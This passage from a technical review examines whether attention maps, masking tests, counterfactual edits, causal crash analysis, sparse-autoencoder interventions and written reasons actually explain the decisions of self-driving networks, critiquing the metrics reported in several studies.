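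The network parked successfully in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 82.4% when it used an ordinary attention module that learned only from the driving task and 81.0% when it had no attention module. The results varied by about four or five points, so the improvement is promising but not large. The collision rate also fell, from 6.2% without the module to 3.5% with it.

This method partly addresses the objection, because its penalty pushes the attention weights towards cells where a small change would alter the controls. Ordinary training doesn't require a cell with a large weight to have any effect on the controls.

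But sensitivity to small changes can differ from influence. In the two-item example, if the weights stay fixed, increasing the first item's value by 0.01 raises the output by 0.009, and the same increase in the second item's value raises it by 0.001. The gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, identical to the attention weights. A map trained to match them would still make the first item nine times as bright, although the second contributes more than five times as much to the output. A parked car can also have a small gradient because the network is already steering away from it as hard as it can, so moving the car slightly wouldn't change the steering even though removing it would change the whole manoeuvre.

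Mixing also remains a problem. The network processes the grid with further image layers before it applies the map, so each cell already contains information from its neighbours. The penalty encourages the map to match the gradient only on the training data, where nothing in the lot moves except the simulated car, so it is unknown how well the map tracks the gradient near a pedestrian.

Chen and colleagues present example maps as evidence of better focus, but these maps come from a later attention step in the decoder, not from the map A that the penalty trains. They are brighter around the target space than the comparison networks' maps, which is plausible, but they don't show whether A matches the controls' sensitivity. An engineer could check this by computing the gradient in new scenes and comparing it with A, then removing parked cars one at a time to see whether the manoeuvre changes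 most when the brightly marked ones are gone.

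## Testing explanations by changing the scene or the network

If a network is steering around a parked van, taking the van away should change the steering. An intervention measures how far such a change moves the network's output:

effect of part i = |F(x) − F(x with part i changed)|

Here F(x) is the output for scene x, such as a steering angle. An attention map does well on this test if changing the bright parts has a large effect on F(x) and changing the dark parts has a small one. The experimenter can black out part of an image, delete a vehicle from a simulator or switch off a unit inside the network. These changes don't all provide evidence for the same claim.

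### Blacking out the bright patches

Kim and Canny's second stage, which removes ineffective patches from the map, is an early test of this kind. Kim and Canny used the following procedure:

1. A program scatters 500 random points over the attention maps of several consecutive frames, with more points where the weights are larger.
2. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together in position and time, and drops the stray ones.
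3. The program draws an outline around each group.
4. It sets every pixel inside one outline to zero, which turns the region black, and runs the network again.
5. If the steering prediction becomes less accurate, the region stays on the map. Otherwise the program removes it.

The program removed 62% of the regions in about seven hours of day and night driving recordings from California, and 58% in about an hour of daytime highway recordings. A bright region picked at random from the unfiltered map therefore probably had no measurable effect on how accurately the network steered. This is strong evidence against premise 1 for this network, and ordinary attention maps have no such filter. However, the percentages count faint and bright regions equally, so the filter may have removed mostly faint ones.

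Kim and Canny also tested for a loss of accuracy, which isn't the same as a change in the output. Suppose the driver steers 3 degrees, the network predicts 4, and after masking a region it predicts 2. The error is one degree both times, so the region looks irrelevant even though it moved the steering by two degrees. A region that makes the steering worse would also disappear from the map, because masking it improves accuracy, yet an engineer looking for faults would most want to see that region. Comparing the two predictions with each other instead of with the driver's action would solve both problems.

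The filter tests only regions that were already bright on the map. It can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't find a road sign that influenced the steering and stayed dark.

Kim and Canny's introduction describes a slightly different intervention, in which they set a region's attention weights to zero and leave the pixels unchanged. The two could give different results. Blackening a sign removes it from every cell whose vector draws on those pixels. Setting the weights to zero removes only the cells under the outline, so neighbouring cells may still contain part of the sign.

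### Are masked images a fair test?

Masking a van with a black polygon produces a motorway image unlike anything in the training recordings. The network may steer differently because of the polygon rather than the van's absence, in which case the test measures how the network reacts to unfamiliar images.

This objection mostly affects the regions that Kim and Canny kept. When a black patch doesn't change the steering, neither the missing content nor the strange patch seems to have had an effect, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the region didn't matter. The two effects could cancel out, but they are unlikely to do so in three regions out of five. If some of the regions they kept affected the steering only because of the patch, the true share of ineffective regions was higher than 62%.

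A simple control is to put a patch of the same size and shape on a dark part of the map. If that changes the steering just as much, the effect of the first patch is weak evidence that the network was using what was under it. Engineers can also train the network on images with random black patches, so that such patches are no longer unfamiliar input. But the test results then apply to the retrained network, which may rely on different parts of the scene than the network in the car does.

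A more ambitious solution is to replace the patch with something realistic. Researchers call an edited input that produces a different decision a counterfactual. To find one, a program can search for an image x′ that minimises

loss(F(x′), desired decision) + λ · d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the network makes the desired decision, such as "go" where it previously stopped. The second term is the distance between the edited image and the original. A larger λ keeps the edit smaller but doesn't guarantee that the result is realistic. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) points out that a search can stay close to the original and still ignore what real data look like, and that people have trouble understanding the results. For example, the edit might be a faint speckle across the whole image. An engineer would learn that the speckle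 makes the network choose "go", but not whether the traffic light mattered.

Two methods for driving edit the scene with a generative model trained beforehand to produce images. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), STEEX changes the style of a scene while keeping its layout, and OCTET can also move objects. STEEX could therefore show that the network's decision would change to "go" if a traffic light were a different colour, but testing whether it would change if a van were further to the left requires a method such as OCTET. The survey also describes an earlier method that removes objects from the scene until the decision changes from "stop" to "go".

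These edits are easier to interpret than a black polygon, but the generative model may change more than one thing. If it turns the light green and also brightens the road, either change could have changed the network's decision from stop to go. Applying them separately would show which one did. A search for the smallest edit also finds only one way to change the decision, and there may be others.

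Removing an object from a simulator or deleting a row from PlanT's list avoids most of these difficulties, but the remaining scene can still be unusual. Deleting one car from a queue leaves a gap that real drivers would have closed, and deleting a traffic light leaves a junction with a stop line and no apparent reason for it. A car could still meet such scenes, though, so engineers have reason to care what it would do in them.

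### Two scores that measure something else

Renz and colleagues turned their test of PlanT's rankings, in which the rule-based program that PlanT had learned from responds only to the top-ranked vehicle, into a score:

relative filtered driving score = driving score with one vehicle visible / driving score with all vehicles visible

A score near 1 means that the rule-based program drives almost as well with only the selected vehicle in the scene as with all of them. The score supports Renz and colleagues' conclusion that PlanT can identify the most relevant vehicle, even when it is far away. But the rule-based program receives the filtered scene, so the result shows which vehicles matter for driving and doesn't measure what affects PlanT's own decisions.

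The difference is largest when PlanT makes a mistake. Suppose PlanT brakes because of a car behind it and ignores a cyclist in front. A faithful ranking would put the car behind first. The rule-based program, responding only to that car, would hit the cyclist and get a low score. If the ranking wrongly put the cyclist first, the score would be high. To test faithfulness, an experimenter would have to give the filtered list to PlanT itself and check whether its path stayed the same. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez came closer to this test when they deleted inputs to PlanT 2.0, because they measured the effect on the planner's own output.

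Adding noise is another way of changing the scene, and here the idea is that a good explanation should stay the same. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DRIVE*, applied this test to a network known as DCG, which doesn't use an attention map as its explanation. DCG compares camera frames with written descriptions of driving scenes, computes a similarity score for each, and predicts the steering angle and the distance ahead from these scores. The descriptions with the highest scores serve as the explanation. Lai and colleagues measured how many of them remain after a disturbance. If T is the set of the k highest-scoring descriptions before it and T′ the set after it, then

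overlap = (number of descriptions in both T and T′) / k

For example, if two of the top four descriptions remain, the overlap is 0.5. DRIVE is a version of DCG with extra training to keep the descriptions and predictions stable.

| Disturbance | Overlap, DCG | Overlap, DRIVE | Steering error, DCG | Steering error, DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.34 | 2.32 |
| Image noise, 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 2.57 | 0.67 |
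| Image noise, 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| Noise in the network's parameters, 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 2.61 | 2.40 |
| Noise in the network's parameters, 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 42.62 | 10.37 |

The extra training helped, but more than half of DRIVE's top descriptions still changed with each disturbance in the table. This is a weakness because an investigator who gets a different explanation from a slightly grainier copy of the same video can't rely on either explanation.

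Lai and colleagues also say that DRIVE provides faithful explanations, but these results don't support that. When they doubled the noise in the parameters, DCG's steering error grew about sixteenfold, yet its overlap, the stability score, rose slightly. A network that gave the same explanation for every scene would have a perfect overlap of 1. Image noise also made the steering more accurate in three of the four cases, which is hard to explain.

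### A red light and a stopped car

Suppose a self-driving car has stopped at a red light behind another stopped car. The network controlling it could be an either-cause network, which stops if there is a red light or a stopped car ahead, or a car-only network, which stops for the car and ignores the light.

| Scene | Either-cause network | Car-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, stopped car | stops | stops |
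| Red light, no car | stops | drives on |
| Green light, stopped car | stops | stops |
| Green light, no car | drives on | drives on |

The networks differ in only one of the four combinations, a red light with no car.

An experimenter starts from the first row and changes one thing at a time. With the safer, either-cause network driving, the self-driving car stays stopped whether the light turns green or the car ahead disappears. Both effects are zero, as in the earlier example of two pedestrians on a crossing. Kim and Canny's rule would therefore remove both regions from the map, leaving nothing to explain why the car stopped. With the dangerous, car-only network, removing the car ahead makes the self-driving car move off, so the test correctly identifies the car ahead as the cause.

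Kim and Canny may have discarded some regions only because another region was enough to produce the same steering. A network that can follow either the left or the right lane marking would steer equally well with one of them masked, so the filter would remove both from the map. The share of truly irrelevant regions could therefore be lower than 62%, although given the earlier objection about strange images, it could also be higher. Masking regions together as well as separately would help to distinguish redundant regions from irrelevant ones.

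### Finding what caused a crash

Philosophers discuss the same problem with a story about two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match would have been enough to start the fire, so the forest would have burned without the first arsonist and also without the second. It would be odd to conclude that neither caused the fire. The theory of actual causality gives definitions that handle such cases, and Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applied it to crashes of a simulated car. They use two definitions:

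- A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone, and that stops doing so if it is made any smaller.
- An obstacle's responsibility is 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest set that contains the obstacle and whose removal changes the outcome, with no unnecessary members.

For the either-cause network, the red light and the car ahead are each a sufficient explanation of the stop. Both must be removed before the self-driving car moves, so m is 2 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. For the car-only network, the car ahead has a responsibility of 1 and the light has 0. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two networks and explains the safer one's stop, which had no explanation before.

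Elimelech and colleagues collected 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simulator in which a neural network steers a car along a track with circular obstacles. A set of obstacles counts as an explanation only if the car's sensor had detected all of them before the crash and the car still crashes in the same place when the other obstacles are removed. In one example, removing an obstacle made the car hit a different one, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

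Testing every combination of obstacles takes many simulation runs. Elimelech and colleagues therefore remove obstacles at random to estimate each one's responsibility. They then start from an empty track, add obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash happens again, and look for a smaller set among those. The table gives medians for the version that used 200 random samples:

| Obstacles on the track | Runs, testing every combination | Runs, guided search | Obstacles in the explanation |
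|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 3 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 3 |

The guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case. It was slower on simple tracks and about three times as fast with 15 obstacles. The saving of "orders of magnitude" reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* applies only to a version that skips the last step, and only if the random samples are not counted. With 15 obstacles and 100 samples, that version's median explanation contained 9.5 obstacles instead of 3.

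Removing an obstacle is a drastic change. A follow-up study by largely the same group, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), moves obstacles instead. It defines an obstacle's responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest total change in the obstacles' positions that involves that obstacle and alters the outcome. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so each had a responsibility of 1 under the older definition. Under the new definition, their responsibilities were 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36. The three highest values belong to the three obstacles that reproduce the crash on their own.

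Removing either of the other two obstacles from the full track prevents the crash, but the crash still happens on a track with neither. This is possible because obstacles interact. One obstacle may push the car towards danger only when another has already pushed it the other way. Whether the crash would have happened without an obstacle is therefore a separate question from whether that obstacle would have been enough to cause it. An attention map gives each object a single brightness, with no indication of which question that brightness relates to.

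Yaacov and colleagues tested their method on 15 types of track in two simulators, with 100 crashes on each. The new ranking placed obstacles that belong to sufficient explanations higher than the old one did in 74 of 75 comparisons, and the two tied in the other.

These methods need no access to the network's inner state, so they could provide an independent check on attention maps. An engineer could take a planner that attends to objects, collect its crashes in a simulator, and check whether the objects with the most attention weight are the ones in the methods' explanations. Neither study does this. Both use simple obstacles on an isolated track and assume that the same scene always produces the same run. A crash on a public road happens once, among people who react to each other, and investigators would have to reconstruct it in a simulator before they could remove anything from the scene.

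### How a network learns the wrong cause

Ordinary imitation learning can produce the car-only network. Suppose that in the recordings the car nearly always reaches a red light behind other cars, and that only 3 frames in 100 show a red light with no car ahead. The car-only network matches the driver in the other 97, so learning to respond to the light would reduce its training error only slightly. It would also score 97% in an open-loop test on similar recordings. On the road, it would drive through every red light where it was first in line.

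In this causal confusion, a network relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan and colleagues, 2019) identified it as a basic problem of imitation learning. A network with this fault typically has a low error on recordings but performs poorly when it is in control, according to *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Better imitation of the same recordings won't necessarily fix the fault, since they contain few of the scenes that would expose it.

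Interventions can both reveal causal confusion and correct it. As *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) explains, de Haan and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. Train a network to describe the scene with separate variables, such as one for the light and one for the car ahead.
2. Train a driving network that can act on any chosen subset of these variables.
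3. Let it act in the environment with different subsets, and keep the one that works.

With two variables, the light and the car ahead, there are four subsets: neither, the light alone, the car ahead alone, or both. Putting the self-driving car first in line at a red light would immediately rule out the subset with only the car ahead. But the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and de Haan and colleagues tested their solution only in simplified settings. Researchers also can't try out bad subsets on a public road. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid that step by varying the system's starting state, but they demonstrated their method on two simple control tasks, not on driving.

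*Fighting Copycat Agents* focuses on a common form of the problem, in which a network that receives past frames learns to repeat the previous action. A driver waiting at a light has usually been there for some time, so "stay stopped if you were stopped" fits most of the recordings. Removing both the light and the car ahead from the current frame may not change such a network's decision, because the cause lies in earlier frames. An attention map of the current frame could highlight the light and the car even though neither caused the decision. Kim and Canny's network has a memory, so it could in principle learn a similar shortcut for steering.

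A faithful attention map can help an engineer find causal confusion if the engineer looks at the right scenes. The car-only network's map should be dark on a red light even when no other car is present. But in the usual scene with a queue, a map that is bright on the stopped car looks reasonable and gives no sign that the network would run the light if no other car were there.

### Switching off concepts inside the network

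All the interventions so far change what goes into the network. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, change its inner state. They mainly studied GTRS, a planner that considers a fixed set of candidate paths and predicts several scores for each, such as whether the car would stay on the road, avoid collisions, obey traffic lights and make progress. It then chooses the best path. Their method works as follows:

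1. Take the vector x that the planner computes for a candidate path just before the scoring step.
2. Train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate x into a list z of 256 units, at most 64 of which can be active at once. It learns to rebuild the original from this list, so that x ≈ Dz, where the columns of the matrix D are fixed directions. Training minimises the squared difference between x and Dz.
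3. Look up the scenes in which each unit is most active. If they all show a car directly ahead, call it a "car ahead" unit.
4. Replace one unit's value with its average and see how much each score changes.
5. Set chosen units to zero in every scene and let the planner choose its paths from the new scores.

The limit in step 2 matters because a single number in x usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. With few units active at a time, each is more likely to stand for one thing that a person can recognise, although Motzkus and Bernhard point out that there is no guarantee that every unit will. The effect in step 4 is

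effect of unit i on score h = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

where f_h is the part of the planner that computes score h.

This step produced a finding very like the red-light example. The "car ahead" units affected every score Motzkus and Bernhard examined, including the score for obeying traffic lights. They think the planner learned this because a car close in front often means that there is a junction or a light. The result shows that the planner's traffic-light score depends partly on the car ahead, though it doesn't prove that the planner doesn't use the lights themselves.

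An attention map couldn't have shown this, because it would be bright on the car ahead whether that car affected the collision score, the traffic-light score or both. Attention weights are also never negative, so a map can't show that something counted against the chosen path. In one scene, a unit for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active, but it lowered the score of the straight path that the planner chose. The effects can also differ between paths in the same scene. For paths that would probably hit the car in front, Motzkus and Bernhard found that the "car ahead" units had a much larger effect on the collision scores, as they should.

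They also removed whole inputs. Removing the rear camera from a second planner, iPad, left the units unchanged, which suggests that the planner had learned to drive without that camera.

For the last step, Motzkus and Bernhard chose a unit that seemed to have a bad influence on several scores, along with two others that were closely correlated with it. They switched off all three and evaluated the planner on NAVSIM, where the scores below come from the benchmark and not from the planner's own predictions:

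| Score | Autoencoder in place | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without the autoencoder, had an overall score of 0.524, so the altered version scored higher without retraining. The altered version also made less progress and planned more cautious paths.

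This is strong evidence that the three units affect the driving, but weaker evidence that Motzkus and Bernhard understood what they had switched off, because they don't say what the units stand for. They also don't report what happens when three randomly chosen units are off, which matters because the overall score seems easy to change. With no units switched off, the planner's score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across five autoencoders of the same basic type. The highest of these scores beat the original planner's, although the only change was that the autoencoder rebuilt x slightly differently. Switching off the three units produced a bigger gain than that, but some of it might occur with any disturbance that makes the planner more cautious.

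The objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies inside the network. With the three units off, the scoring step may receive vectors that never occurred in training, though zero is a normal value for most units because no more than 64 of the 256 are active at a time. Replacing a unit with its average, as in step 4, is a gentler change. Repeating the last step with averages would show whether the gain depends on using zeros.

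The same method could directly test whether the planner responds to traffic lights. An experimenter could take scenes with both a red light and a stopped car, switch off the "car ahead" units, and check the traffic-light score of a path that crosses the stop line. The score would stay low if the planner were responding to the light and rise if it had been relying on the car. The benchmark's average score for obeying lights can't distinguish these cases, because it was already 0.999 before Motzkus and Bernhard changed anything.

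## Reasons given in words

An attention map can highlight a traffic light without showing whether the network responded to the light's colour or only used the light as a sign of a junction. Premise 2 of the safety argument, that where the model attended explains why it acted, is weakest in cases like this. A sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red" would be more informative, since it gives the colour as the reason for the action. But in many systems a separate part of the network generates the sentence, and that part may have little information about how the driving part reached its decision.

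### Sentences tied to the controller's attention

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, a follow-up to Kim and Canny's steering network, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to explain the first one in English. To train it, they built BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 dashcam videos (about 77 hours) with more than 26,000 annotated actions. Mechanical Turk workers who knew US driving rules took the viewpoint of a driving instructor. For each action, they wrote what the driver did and, separately, why. For example, one driver changes lanes "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

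The controller computes attention weights over a grid of 12 by 20 cells and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. After training it, the researchers froze it and trained a text generator to write a description and a reason for each stretch of video. The generator always receives the controller's two outputs. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of giving it information from the image:

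- With strong alignment, the generator receives the controller's own weighted sums and has no map of its own.
- With weak alignment, the generator computes its own map over the image, and a penalty during training pushes this map towards the controller's. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two.
- With no alignment, the generator computes its own map without any penalty.

Kim and colleagues call the sentences from the two aligned versions introspective explanations, because they draw on the controller's internal state. Sentences from the unaligned version are rationalisations, which justify the behaviour after the fact. Kim and colleagues argue that a rationalisation can help people accept the car but does less to help them understand what causes its behaviour. In one example, the car slows down and the controller's map is bright on the vehicle ahead. Sentences from the aligned versions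 attribute the slowing to the slow vehicle, while the unaligned version produces "because it's turning to the right".

The sentences were scored with CIDEr-D, which measures their similarity to the annotators' sentences by counting shared phrases, with more weight on unusual ones. Three people also rated the descriptions and reasons for 250 stretches of video, and a sentence passed if at least two of them considered it correct.

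| Version | CIDEr-D, reasons | Reasons people accepted | Descriptions people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

People accepted about two thirds of the reasons from every version, and weak alignment and no alignment differed by only five cases out of 250. Strong alignment, which ties the text most closely to the controller, did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places where a stop sign could be, and that this interferes with the generator. If they are right, staying closer to what the controller used made the text less acceptable to people, so greater faithfulness reduced plausibility in this case.

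Alignment accounts for only part of the higher CIDEr-D scores. The aligned versions in the table explain a controller trained to have sparser attention maps. With the ordinary controller, strong alignment scored 62.2 and weak alignment 64.2, compared with 62.0 for no alignment. The sparser controller also drove a little worse, with an average acceleration error of 2.68 m/s² instead of 2.29.

Alignment ties the generator to the places where the controller attended, but not to how the controller used the information there. Suppose the controller brakes for a stopped car with a red light directly above it, and one patch of high attention covers both. The generator may write "because the light is red", since annotators often give that reason, even if the light's colour had no effect on the braking. Strong alignment doesn't prevent this, because the controller's weighted sum can include colour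 information that its later layers don't use.

Many reasons can also be guessed from the action alone. In 165 clips where two annotators had described the action in identical words, Kim and colleagues found that the similarity between the annotators' reasons was 200.7 on the CIDEr scale. When they used a reason from a different video with the same action description, the similarity was still 136.7, about two thirds as high. The text generator receives the controller's outputs, so it can write a fairly good reason for braking just from the fact that the car is braking.

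Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are themselves rationalisations, because the annotators watched somebody else drive. They also acknowledge that nobody can collect true examples of a controller's reasons. They present the better match with human sentences as a gain in plausibility.

### Giving the action to the reason branch

Most networks for BDD-OIA choose from its 21 fixed reasons instead of writing sentences. An action branch and a reason branch work side by side from the same image features, and neither receives the other's output. Hosseini Azad and colleagues object that the reason branch then has to explain a decision without knowing what the decision was, so the network could output "stop" together with "road is clear". In their own network, the action branch first computes a probability for each of the four actions, and the reason branch receives these along with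 the image features v:

reasons = R(v, p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

They present this as new, although the BDD-X text generator already received the controller's outputs in 2018.

On BDD-OIA, Hosseini Azad and colleagues' network had an overall F1 of 0.551 for reasons, compared with 0.538 for the best of eight earlier networks, and a mean F1 of 0.384, compared with 0.342. Its overall F1 for actions was 0.710, slightly below the best earlier score of 0.734. It is hard to tell how much the action input contributed, because the network also combines image features in a new way, and they don't identify any of the many versions they compare as the same network without that input.

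The action input should make contradictions rarer, but it also lets the reasons adapt to the action the network selects. Suppose a fault makes the network select "move forward" at a red light. The reason branch receives a high probability for moving forward and may output "traffic light is green" because the two usually occur together in the training data. Without the action input, it might have output "traffic light", the label for a light that requires stopping, and an engineer would have noticed the conflict. A reason that depends on the action is closer to a rationalisation than to an introspective explanation. An engineer could measure this dependence by keeping the image fixed, overwriting the four action probabilities, and counting how many reasons change.

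### Scoring the action and the reason together

Separate F1 scores for actions and reasons give a network credit for a correct reason even when it chose the wrong action. Hosseini Azad and colleagues therefore propose the Joint F1 score, which counts pairs. They list 33 permitted pairs of an action and a reason: nine for moving forward, twelve for stopping, and six for each of the two turns. For one image, let J be the set of permitted pairs in which the annotators gave both the action and the reason, and Ĵ the set in which the network gave both. Then

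joint F1 = 2 × (number of pairs in both J and Ĵ) / (number in J + number in Ĵ)

As with ordinary F1, the overall score averages over images, and the mean score averages over the 33 pairs.

If the annotators gave "stop" with the reasons "traffic light" and "solid line on the left", and the network predicts "move forward" with the same two reasons, its ordinary F1 for reasons is 1 but its joint F1 is 0. This is because "traffic light" isn't a permitted reason for moving forward, and the annotators didn't pair "solid line on the left" with "move forward".

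The network's overall joint F1 on BDD-OIA was 0.487 and its mean joint F1 was 0.368, compared with 0.462 and 0.319 for Feng and colleagues' network, the only other one tested. An average F1 is not a share of cases, so Hosseini Azad and colleagues are mistaken when they interpret 0.487 as the right decision for the right reason in 48.73% of cases. A network that scored 0.5 on every image would average 0.5 without getting any image completely right.

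The list of permitted pairs is also loose. In 18 of the 33, the reason explains why a lane change is impossible. "No lane on the left" is a permitted reason for both stopping and moving forward, though it explains neither. The dataset is part of the problem, because annotators listed actions and reasons separately without recording which reason belonged to which action. Hosseini Azad and colleagues recommend that future annotators label the pairs directly.

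Jing, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *InAction*, had already criticised BDD-OIA's labels on related grounds. They doubt that 21 fixed reasons can cover everything that matters in traffic. Some of the reasons are also too coarse. For example, an obstacle in the right lane may or may not prevent a right turn, depending on its distance. The step from reason to action is often unclear too. In one case they describe, Xu and colleagues' network output the reasons "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: car" and the action "move forward", with nothing to show why the green light outweighed the car. Joint F1 may not reflect this problem. "Obstacle: car" isn't a permitted reason for moving forward, so if only permitted pairs count, it doesn't affect the score, and the network could get a perfect joint F1 for an answer that includes a reason against its own action.

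Jing and colleagues reversed the order in their network. It learns typical image patterns for each action, and a final layer computes the action from these patterns and the predicted reasons. A change in the reasons can therefore change the action. But the network then adds a second action prediction, computed from the image features without the reasons, so a wrong reason doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong action.

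Even a perfect joint F1 would leave premise 2 unsupported. Suppose the car-only network from the earlier example, which stops for a stopped car ahead and ignores traffic lights, had a reason branch. At a red light behind a stopped car, annotators would probably give "stop" with "traffic light" and "obstacle: car". The reason branch can learn to detect red lights from the image features, so it could give both reasons and get a perfect score. The network would still drive through the next red light if no car were stopped ahead. Matching the labels shows that a reason is acceptable for the scene, but not that the network stopped for that reason.

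### Reasons that come before the path

Vision-language-action models seem to avoid this problem, because many of them write the reason first and compute the path afterwards. Let x stand for everything the model receives, including the camera images and the car's recent motion. The model produces a text c and then a path a:

c is drawn from p(c | x), and a is drawn from p(a | c, x)

The text can therefore influence the path, which a sentence written afterwards cannot do. But the path also depends directly on x, so training might produce a model that computes almost the same path whatever the text contains.

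Models get from text to path in different ways, as Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA writes its text and then generates tokens that encode the path, so the text is part of the context for every path token. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence about causes, and a separate path generator then works from the language model's internal state. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives only one vector from the language model, not the text.

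### Labels written with the future in view

These models learn to write reasons from labels, and the labeller usually knows what the car did next. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, built a system in which one model writes a short piece of reasoning and a driving instruction, and a second model turns the instruction into waypoints. For scenes from nuScenes, they had a language model write the reasoning labels. Their prompt contains a front camera image and the car's future action, and asks for a sentence that justifies this action. (For simulated scenes, the labels come from object annotations and only describe the other road users, for example a red car one lane to the left.)

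The labels in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) have a similar origin. The dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, chosen because something unusual made the car change its behaviour. A language model wrote the reasons for each decision, and its input included the path the car then took. Experts checked the results and agreed with about 85% of the decision labels before making corrections. Huang and colleagues call the labels "future-grounded explanations", say that they don't recover the driver's intentions, and list hindsight as a limitation.

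Labelling a decision with knowledge of what the car did next isn't new. The BDD-X annotators could move back and forth through the video, and the language model that proposed objects for FocusDrive had access to the car's later path. A labeller who knows that the car braked won't write a reason for accelerating, but will look for something in the scene that could justify the braking, and will usually find it. If the driver braked out of confusion, or because of a noise that the cameras couldn't record, the labeller may blame a pedestrian on the pavement. A model trained on such labels learns what a reasonable observer would say about a human driver's action. The labels don't describe the model's own computation, which didn't exist when they were written.

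Hindsight can also bring in information the driver didn't have. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by identifying the important parts of the scene from only past and current observations. The future path still determines which action the label has to explain.

The labels still seem useful for training. Huang and colleagues trained several versions of the same planner and scored their paths from 0 to 100 on recorded scenes, in open loop. The version that learned only from paths scored 64.98. Adding the reasons for decisions raised the score to 70.91, and also adding labels about spatial relations and alternative actions raised it to 73.09. All these versions planned without writing any reasons at test time, so the gain didn't require stated reasons.

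Huang and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its decision and reasons and then used them to compute the path. It scored 70.23, no better than the 70.91 of the version that learned from the same kind of labels but wrote nothing. It also took 1.7 seconds per scene instead of 0.2. An earlier study by Song and colleagues, which Manalu and colleagues discuss, also found that driving models trained without written reasoning could still plan well. Song and colleagues proposed that such reasoning is a by-product of planning, not a cause of it.

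In SteerVLA the reasoning has an even more limited role, because the model that computes the waypoints receives only the instruction. Any influence of the reasoning has to pass through that instruction. Detailed instructions and reasoning labels together raised the closed-loop driving score in CARLA from 88.8 to 90.7, but Gao and colleagues didn't test the two separately. This design makes the instruction's effect easy to check, since an engineer can rewrite the instruction and see whether the waypoints change. In an example from the same paper, an earlier model called SimLingo generated a written plan to slow down to follow a blue vehicle ahead, but it braked too late to avoid a collision.

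### Changing the words

Manalu and colleagues tested the influence of the text directly in AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models. They kept the images fixed, edited the text that the model had written, and let the model compute a new path from the edited version. They used five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision | Passing a truck on the left becomes passing it on the right |
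| Negate the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes continuing because the way is clear |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow a car |
| Replace the text with filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length |
| Delete the text | No text at all |

A model might also react to a mere change of wording. The researchers therefore paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

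effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

where D measures the distance between two paths. To have a scale for comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the camera images.

They found that changing the meaning of the text moved the path far less than blanking the cameras did. This held across models and datasets, and they conclude that the stated reasons are weakly coupled to the driving.

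Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, though, so the effect of editing the text can be small by comparison and still matter on the road. Passing a truck on the wrong side may require a shift of only two or three metres. Comparing the path produced after the edit with the path the new text describes would be more informative. If the text is changed to "stop" and the car keeps going, the text did not control the car, however the change in its path compares with the effect of blanking the cameras.

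Another objection is that a good driving model should resist some of these edits. If the cameras show a pedestrian on the crossing and the edited text says the way is clear, the model should stop anyway. This is a fair defence of the model's safety, but it doesn't support the claim that the text explains the action, because the model is then responding to the images. The text and the image could also each be enough to make the car stop, like the red light and the stopped car in the earlier example. An experimenter could check this by removing the pedestrian from the image and leaving the original text in place. If the car still stopped, the text would have an influence of its own.

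In their second experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the images but let the model write a new text. They found the object the model had named in its reason, such as a vehicle, and erased it from every camera frame with an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections. Five people rated a sample of these edits 4.6 out of 5 on average for realism and accuracy, so the objection to the black polygons in Kim and Canny's test applies less here. After discarding scenes with visible traces of the object, they had 164 cases for Alpamayo-R1, 157 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 104 for AutoVLA.

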